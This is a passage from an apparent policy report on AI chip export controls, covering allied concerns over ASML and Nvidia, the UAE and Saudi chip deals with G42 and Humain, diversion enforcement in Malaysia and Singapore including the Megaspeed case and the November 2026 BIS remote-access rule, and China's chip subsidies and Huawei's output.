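The allies have grounds to object if the United States asked them to give up something that it allowed itself. It mostly did not do so with chipmaking machines, since American toolmakers face restrictions at least as strict as ASML's. The public terms of the 2023 Dutch and Japanese controls concern machines, and no published agreement obliges the United States to withhold finished chips. Selling the chips while withholding the machines is also a consistent strategy, because a chip goes out of date in a few years, while a machine lets a Chinese factory make new chips for much longer.

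The costs of that strategy fall unevenly, however. ASML would give up billions of euros in sales a year while Nvidia was allowed to sell. Dutch restraint also achieves less in the short run if Chinese AI companies can get finished chips from the United States. The rules treat South Korean memory inconsistently too. Each H200 contains high-bandwidth memory of a kind that BIS does not let Samsung and SK Hynix sell to China separately, yet the same memory can legally reach Tencent inside an Nvidia product. South Korea has little reason to complain, since its companies earn money from the memory either way.

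### Do allied governments use the argument?

ASML, which wanted looser export rules, complained of American double standards long before the H200 sales. In December 2022 its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's sales but 25 per cent or more of sales at American equipment makers.

In their statements against the MATCH Act in November and December 2026, allied ministers Sjoerdsma, Jetten and Šefčovič focused on sovereignty and coercion between partners. They did not point out that Washington was approving hundreds of thousands of AI chips for China while demanding that ASML give up customers, although the licensing records became public just as the dispute peaked. Sjoerdsma came closest when he complained that the bill put Europe at a disadvantage, but his complaint did not depend on the Nvidia approvals.

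One likely reason is that pointing to Nvidia would not help the Dutch. Most members of Congress who want to restrict ASML also oppose the H200 sales, and the negotiators who want the MATCH Act in the defence bill also want to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China. A Dutch minister who complained about Nvidia would give them a reason to tighten both sets of rules. ASML also profits from Nvidia's growth, because TSMC buys ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips.

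The public record only weakly supports the claim that Nvidia's sales caused Dutch resistance. The Dutch government tightened its rules in 2024, before the H20 and H200 deals, and began to resist openly when the MATCH Act threatened a much larger loss. The exceptions the United States makes for itself may still influence what ministers decide in private.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that directly affected allies. It ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) attributes the order to domestic worries about cybersecurity. It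 says officials chose export controls because they were the strongest legal tool available at short notice, and hardly considered the effect on allies.

Leicht, who had previously advised allies to manage their dependence on American AI, took the episode as evidence that they might have to build their own frontier models. The essay outlines a project led by the EU, Canada and Australia that would cost about $500 billion over four years, most of it public money. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees and Washington could offer each a better deal to stay out.

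Governments have been much more cautious. Brookings presents the suspension as a concrete example of the danger for "middle powers", but the spending it describes has not risen to match. In February 2025 the EU set a goal of €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026, about six weeks after the suspension, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories, and South Korea chose its national model teams in 2025. Both programmes have industrial aims that do not depend on what happened to Fable 5.

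The US government has also considered discouraging such projects. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling 35 governments that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover cooperation among allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

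Allies who want independence from American models would still need American chips. Leicht's project would require about three million Blackwell-class chips, and Noetra plans a cluster of roughly 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. BIS could refuse licences for either project. Brookings suggests that allies jointly buy reserves of advanced chips, but they would have to ask Washington for more with each new generation.

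## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: state-owned buyers of AI chips

The governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have accepted dependence on American chips, at least for now. Both want their own AI industries and have promised Washington security measures and investment in return for chips. Unlike ASML and Nvidia, the Gulf's state-owned AI companies are buyers, so they risk losing their supply if their governments break a promise.

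### G42, MGX and Humain

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the company in charge of Abu Dhabi's largest AI project. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a Georgetown University study, treats G42 as effectively controlled by the UAE government. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, and another subsidiary, Core42, sells cloud computing.

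G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, set up the investment company MGX in 2024. In July 2026 a consortium that includes MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock bought Aligned, an American data-centre operator, at a valuation of $40 billion. The buyers committed $5 billion to the company (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*).

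Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. Humain launched in May 2025 and aims to process 7 per cent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity.

Project costs give some idea of the budgets. The first phase of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi will cost $30 billion. Chavez estimates that Humain's first Nvidia data centres could cost up to $6.4 billion. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Humain signed financing deals worth about a tenth of that. Humain is also preparing a public share sale, but Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) gives no date or size for it.

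### From Huawei to Microsoft

G42 used to run Huawei equipment and owned stakes in several Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. It removed the equipment and sold the stakes around the time of a deal that Microsoft announced in April 2024. Chavez says that G42 took both steps voluntarily and that they went further than the deal required.

Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract between the companies that the American and UAE governments helped to negotiate. G42 promised to obey American export law, screen out Chinese customers and prevent diversion. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to review G42's compliance. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

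Nobody has released the agreement's text. The agreement also leaves Microsoft to police a company that it partly owns and sells to, which gives Microsoft some reason to avoid finding fault. But Microsoft would have a lot to lose in Washington if a Chinese customer got past its checks.

In September 2024 the Biden administration approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. G42 owns the building, but Microsoft runs the cloud systems inside it. This arrangement does not appear to cover G42's projects with other suppliers.

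### The May 2025 agreement

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a technology partnership and a five-gigawatt, ten-square-mile AI campus that G42 would build. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers and to reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers.

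The White House (2025) announced that the UAE had also committed to investing in, building or financing American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This was part of a ten-year plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The UAE agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, according to a White House statement quoted by Arab Times. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips.

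Under a preliminary deal, American companies could ship up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the UAE each year. G42 would get 100,000, and American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle would install the other 400,000 in their own systems there. American companies would therefore control most of the computing power in the UAE. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require detailed logs and American inspections.

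The first large licences came six months later, in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Business Recorder valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, and at that price 500,000 chips a year would cost about $14 billion. G42's licence covered only about a third of its expected annual share, but it was still more than two and a half times the basic allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE through 2027.

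The Commerce Department required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". When the licences were announced, BIS was "engaging" with the companies about those requirements and promised to monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, Bloomberg).

### Chips without a licence

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes most of Washington's closest allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the full rule, lists who may now receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

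- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the list. The commerce secretary decides whether to add names to the list after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which reviews ordinary licence applications, has no stated role in that decision.

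BIS estimated that the easier rules would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork, so reducing paperwork is very unlikely to have been the main purpose. BIS's stated reasons for the change include the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

The condition on ownership is unusual, and the rule does not define what makes a company American. Five days after the rule took effect, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Selling a few per cent might satisfy a lenient official, but it would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge.

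### The campus after the Iranian attacks

In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the new campus as a possible target. Reuters' sources said in September that G42 would probably build the first gigawatt where it had planned, near an air base that hosts American troops, and spread the other four across the country. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

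By early December, Khazna had finished and begun commissioning two buildings that will supply the campus's first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

Spreading the campus out would protect it from missiles but make it harder to inspect. American engineers who work at a single large site every day would notice if racks disappeared. If G42 scatters the data centres and the army controls some of them, BIS will depend more on Emirati records.

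### Saudi Arabia's smaller bargain

Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The same month, Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon and a first order of 18,000 Blackwell chips from Nvidia. Humain will operate the Nvidia data centres itself, while Amazon will run its own systems.

In October 2025, Chavez found no Saudi equivalent of the Microsoft agreement and no government framework like the UAE's. Oversight depended on ordinary export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' own compliance staff. The next month, Humain received its licence for 35,000 chips on the same day it announced plans to buy 600,000.

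Construction is at an early stage. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October 2026 Humain also announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia, enough for about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At the same power per chip, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold roughly 64,000 chips.

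Fifty of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer, but The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) notes that Humain has not named the customer. The July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia. The UAE was among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but Saudi Arabia was not.

### What outsiders can check

| Promise | Who made it | What is public | Who checks |
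|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude Chinese customers and prevent diversion | G42, to Microsoft | Summaries, but not the text | A joint committee of the two companies |
| Align security rules and screen users of the campus | UAE government | General wording in press releases | Both governments |
| Match the UAE's data centres with equal ones in the United States | UAE government | One sentence, with no timetable | Unclear |
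| Meet security and reporting requirements for 35,000 chips each | G42 and Humain | That the requirements exist | BIS |
| Become American companies by 6 April 2027, or reapply | G42 and Core42 | The full rule | BIS |
| Invest $600 billion in the United States | Saudi government | The total | Unclear |

The UAE can keep its promise of matching investment by financing data centres as well as by building them, which makes the promise looser than it sounds. The purchase of Aligned may count towards it, though buying existing data centres adds no computing power. The $5 billion that the consortium committed might add some. MGX is only one of several buyers, so it is hard to say how much of the purchase price or the $5 billion to credit to the UAE.

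BIS has export control staff in the UAE who work with the local authorities. They presumably see the reports that G42 files, but the public does not.

### The case against the sales, and the case for them

Critics worry most about leakage. A Chinese company could obtain the chips through a reseller, or rent them in Abu Dhabi under another firm's name. The UAE is a major trading hub, and in the July rule BIS itself mentions the risk that illicit networks will use the country's good standing and freight links to divert goods. China is also an important trading partner of both Gulf states, and neither government has promised to give up that trade.

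Chavez supports the deals in principle but warns that, without effective oversight, they could spread AI that is "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

Supporters answer that selling chips under conditions gives Washington influence it would lose by refusing to sell. They argue that the Gulf states would then turn to Huawei, and American companies would lose the sales and a say in how the data centres run. Chavez adds that time for such deals may be running out because Chinese chips are improving. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and regards the November licences as a precedent. According to Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security.

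The warning about Huawei is probably weaker today than supporters suggest. China's own AI companies are short of computing power, so Huawei is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands of good chips to spare for the Gulf each year. That could change within a few years.

Washington's influence also depends on its willingness to cut off supply. G42 has to keep buying new chips, but a cut-off would also hurt OpenAI and Oracle, because American companies will use most of the campus and Emirati money is paying for data centres in the United States. The war with Iran gives American officials another reason to overlook a minor breach. The expected penalty, P in the earlier inequality, is therefore lower than the UAE's dependence on Nvidia implies.

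### What the record shows

G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is a visible change, and Washington has responded by allowing it steadily easier access to chips.

Those rewards are weak evidence that the UAE has kept its promises, since BIS also had military and commercial reasons to grant them. In the July rule, BIS praises the UAE's trade controls but cites no inspection or audit of G42. The public evidence that G42 changed suppliers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps Chinese customers out.

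The United States has at least granted chip access in stages, as it did with the benefits it gave Russia over the Indian engine deal, so it still has something to withhold. But the July rule gave up some of this leverage, because only G42's and Core42's exemptions have an expiry date.

### One owner, one supplier

State ownership usually gives a government more reason to break a promise, but in the Gulf it may have the opposite effect, because complying helps state-backed companies get chips. A ruler who cares a great deal about the success of G42, an Emirati AI company, will care just as much about its access to chips.

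Sheikh Tahnoon can also make G42 comply quickly. He needs no new law to make it drop a Chinese supplier, and as national security adviser he knows what Washington wants. Kongsberg's managers could deceive a weak ministry in Oslo, but few managers would try to deceive Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother, or, at Humain, the crown prince. If American officials did find a Chinese company using G42's chips, the UAE's leaders could not easily blame a rogue exporter, the way China's leaders did over the ring magnets.

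But the same owner could reverse the policy just as quickly, and outsiders might not find out for a long time. Selling shares would help a little, since investors in Humain or G42 would expect published accounts. American shareholders would lose money if BIS cut G42 off from chips, and might lobby against such a move.

For now both programmes depend so heavily on Nvidia that Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, treats the upheaval in Nvidia's management as a threat to them. If Huawei could one day supply comparable chips in quantity, the Gulf governments would have much less to lose by breaking their promises to Washington.

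## Malaysia and Singapore: hosts of other countries' data centres

The Gulf governments want American chips for companies they own, whereas Malaysia and Singapore earn most of their AI income from chips that others own. The two countries supply land, electricity, freight and a respected business address, and collect taxes and fees. Neither designs leading AI chips or trains frontier models, although Malaysia packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips. Their customers include American and Chinese companies. Each government is therefore protecting tenants and traders, who can leave, more than a single national champion.

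### Johor's data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and did not resume until 2022. Operators took their plans to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had well over a gigawatt, including sites planned or under construction. Malaysia as a whole has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government has approved 117 projects.

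Google has a $15 billion project in the country, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced plans in 2024 to spend about $2 billion there. Nobody seems to know how much of the industry depends on Chinese customers. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) estimates that between 32 and 63 per cent of South-East Asian capacity is linked to China, a range too wide to show what losing those customers would cost.

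### The Huawei announcement

On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy communications minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. The week before, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export law. The next day the deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. The trade ministry then described the project as a private venture with no government involvement.

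The retraction suggests that Malaysian ministers cared more about American goodwill than about Huawei's offer, though 3,000 chips is a small order and Malaysia lost little by giving it up. One ministry also announced a policy that another disowned within days, which is a poor sign for a government that has to coordinate customs, licensing and investment.

### Centrifuge parts and the 2010 law

Malaysia's export-control law followed a nuclear scandal. In February 2004 The New York Times reported that Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, had made centrifuge parts for Libya as part of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi's son controlled Scomi's parent group. Scomi denied wrongdoing and said that a middleman, B. S. A. Tahir, had led it to believe the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

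The police announced that Tahir had confessed to helping Khan, and the government held him without trial until 2008. Calls for an independent inquiry into Malaysia's role did not lead to one. In 2009 the US State Department sanctioned the Scomi group's chief executive, then lifted the sanctions in 2011 after he contested them. The public record does not establish that Scomi knew where the parts were going, or that the prime minister protected his son's business. But outsiders could not tell whether officials had looked for evidence and found none, or had not looked for it.

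Malaysia's government promised tighter export controls in 2004, but parliament did not pass the Strategic Trade Act until April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak met President Obama in Washington. China also issued several of its export rules shortly before summits with American presidents. The Malaysian act requires permits for exporting, transshipping or brokering listed military and dual-use goods, and sets heavy penalties.

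On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry used the act to require a permit for exporting American AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country. The rule rests on a clause for goods that are not on the official list, which requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or suspect that the goods will serve a restricted purpose. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand.

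The permit rule has two large gaps. It applies only when chips leave Malaysia, so it gives the government no record of who brought them in. It also does not cover foreign customers who rent computing time over the internet, because no chip crosses a border. For chips that do leave, the government relies mainly on the exporter's honesty, as Japan and Norway did in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case.

### Singapore's fraud case and Megaspeed

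In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would finally receive the equipment. The law minister said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, might have contained Nvidia chips, and were part of transactions worth about $390 million. Prosecutors relied on fraud law because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Norwegian prosecutors had faced a similar limit after the Kongsberg sales.

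That month the police and customs also began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data-centre company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. That is about six times the value of the chips that the Commerce Department licensed to G42 and Humain in November 2025.

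American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, gives the American agencies' timeline:

- The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed.
- In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American agents and Singaporean officers checked its premises and interviewed Huang.
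- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The agencies still said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

Singapore ended its investigation of Huang by giving her a stern warning and banning her from re-entering the country for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, according to Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The police found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed, and they did not investigate her for espionage. On 17 November, however, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the Megaspeed investigation was continuing, according to Stan (2026) in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*. The police may have closed the case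 against Huang while still examining the company.

The suspicions about Megaspeed involve two activities that American law has treated differently. Sending controlled chips on to China would break the law, but renting computing power to Chinese customers was generally outside export controls, at least until November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Johor operator with Chinese tenants was therefore using a gap that American officials had left in the rules. BIS now takes a stricter view of some past rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims contestable.

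### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that opening with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States that rent "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Supplying advanced chips to such a data centre now requires a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

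Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 200 of its later GB300 chips, using the conversion in the AI Diffusion Rule. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. In practice an operator has to check every large customer, because it cannot otherwise know which ones have a Chinese parent company.

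A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same document formally repeals. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for stronger enforcement, the day before.

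American companies and their subsidiaries do not need these five-country licences if exporters report the sales. Google can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, while YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that runs Nvidia chips there, needs one. BIS can punish an American parent directly, which is a reason to trust its subsidiary more. But the exception favours American cloud companies over local competitors, as The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) pointed out. The exception does not cover renting computing power to Chinese customers.

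According to its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. Only data centres that were already renting significant computing power to the listed countries' companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. News reports disagreed about the timing. Tang wrote on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get licences.

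BIS also threatened governments directly. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. This raises P, the expected penalty in the earlier inequality, and makes lax enforcement itself punishable.

### How the governments answered

Singapore's government responded on the day of the rule that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and repeated that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls. Josephine Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to work out practical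 arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

Wong thought that Singapore could manage the loss of trade. In 2025 the country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips are in use there. Most of the rest go to buyers elsewhere without entering Singapore. It is therefore impossible to tell from Singapore's records alone where the chips end up, but this gap is not evidence of smuggling.

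Thailand's Board of Investment said the rule would not affect the country, because its main digital investors are American (bangkokbiznews, in Thai, *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ*, 2026). The central bank expected a limited impact (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026).

Malaysia's position took longer to settle. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States.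 He would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Anwar was apparently describing a wider trade negotiation, because BIS's rule neither dictates where American companies send chips they make in Malaysia nor stops Chinese companies from investing there. Malaysia could therefore enforce the rule in full without crossing Anwar's line. But Chinese companies could also fill data centres in Johor with Chinese chips without crossing it, if they had enough to spare. Five days later Anwar called the matter worrying but under control, and sent two ministers to assess the effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

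### Unwilling or unable?

Johari told Malaysia's parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With that list, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry, much as Belfield proposed for a worldwide agreement.

The lack of records is partly a choice, because the government approved all 117 projects and could have required each one to report its chips. Checking the sites would not take a large staff. One team visiting two a week would need a little over a year to see them all, and five teams could do it in about three months. The visits would not catch everything, but Johari would have learned from them who the main importers were. Malaysia passed its permit rule in July 2025 and still lacked this information 16 months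 later.

However, Malaysia acted quickly once it knew which companies to act against. Within weeks of the blacklisting, it ordered operators at the 117 projects not to host Megaspeed or its affiliates, lease them capacity or do business with them. It had also begun reviewing chip shipments with customs and enforcement agencies, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). This supports the view that missing information was part of the problem, although cutting off seven companies that Washington has already blacklisted is an easy test of Malaysia's willingness to act.

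The United States had the same names much earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. A photograph accompanying *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large Megaspeed data centre still under construction at Kota Tinggi in Johor on 22 October 2026. Malaysia had little legal reason to stop the project when Washington had not done so.

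Singapore has less trouble with enforcement capacity than Malaysia. It investigated before Washington blacklisted anyone, brought charges, and let American agents inspect premises. Its prosecutors are limited by the law, because breaking American export rules is not an offence in Singapore. The government could change that, as Norway did after the Kongsberg scandal, but it has shown no wish to. If it changed the law, it would have to enforce all American export rules, including ones that Washington may drop within months.

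Lost investment is a greater concern for Malaysia. On 13 November, three days before the rule, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres. Lenders evidently feared that the data centres would lose access to American chips, so Malaysia cannot recover that financing by being lenient with Chinese tenants. Anwar also has to protect a semiconductor trade with the United States that The News International puts at RM233 billion, more than $50 billion.

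These costs give Malaysia good reason to stop chips from leaving for China, but less reason to turn away Chinese tenants whose chips stay in Johor, because it has no quarrel with China and would lose the rent. In the inequality, B is close to zero for Malaysia, and its compliance depends on access to chips and fear of punishment.

American officials can now easily test Malaysia's explanation. The new licences and the reports on American companies' purchases will give BIS most of the names Johari asked for, though not those of everyone who bought chips before 19 November. If BIS shares the names and Malaysia inspects those importers, a lack of information was probably the main obstacle. If Malaysia still does not inspect them, its ministers are probably protecting the investment.

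## China: building its own chips and talking about AI limits

Most of the controls in the preceding sections target China. Its government has responded by spending heavily on a domestic chip industry, and since 2025 it has also restricted what Chinese companies may buy from Nvidia. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, these controls will matter much less. An agreement to limit compute would also achieve little without China, whose officials began discussing AI risks with American officials in 2026.

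### How the money reaches the chipmakers

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, mostly buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. The government launched it in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second fund of about 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in May 2024. The three funds total roughly $95 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third fund, and six state-owned banks supplied about a third of its capital. Cities and provinces also provide their own funds, land and cheap loans. Under a 2020 State Council policy, companies that make chips at 28 nanometres or finer can pay no corporate income tax for up to ten years.

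Much of the money has been wasted or stolen. A planned 128 billion yuan factory project in Wuhan collapsed without making a chip, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu. Amsden described how the South Korean government could judge its companies by their exports, but Chinese officials have no equally clear measure for chipmakers that sell mainly at home, often to customers the government has told to buy from them.

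The contract chipmaker SMIC is close to being a state-owned enterprise. State-controlled investors, including the Big Fund, are its largest shareholders. Huawei says its employees own it. Huawei's 2022 accounts record 6.55 billion yuan in government grants. In 2023 the American chip industry's trade association estimated that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support for a network of chip plants, but the association's members compete with Huawei, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

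The government also creates demand. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. Some provinces cut electricity bills for data centres that run on Chinese chips, which need more power than foreign chips for the same work. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

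### What Huawei and SMIC can make

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips with ASML's immersion machines, using a process of roughly the generation TSMC introduced in 2018. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two processors and has about four-fifths of the computing speed of Nvidia's H200. The next model, the Ascend 950, was due in 2026. It is no faster than the 910C by Huawei's own specifications, but it uses HBM that Huawei developed itself because of the American ban.

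Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but used about four times as much electricity. China has ample electricity, so this is less of a handicap there than it would be in Europe.

The estimates of output differ widely:

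| Who, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 |
| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Huawei's chips would have 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5 per cent in 2025 |

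These are all forecasts, and none of them counts chips that customers received in 2026. Kessler and McGuire both support controls, so low estimates help their case, while Huawei benefits from high ones. SMIC does not publish the share of its chips that it discards as faulty, and HBM may limit production more than processors do. According to CSIS, TSMC also made more than two million Ascend processors for companies acting on Huawei's behalf before stopping in 2024, so some Ascend chips were not Chinese-made.

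If Huawei met the 600,000 target, its flagship chips would match about 480,000 H200s. That is a little over half of what BIS had licensed for China by May 2026, so Huawei can still be important in China even though it is far behind Nvidia in the world market.

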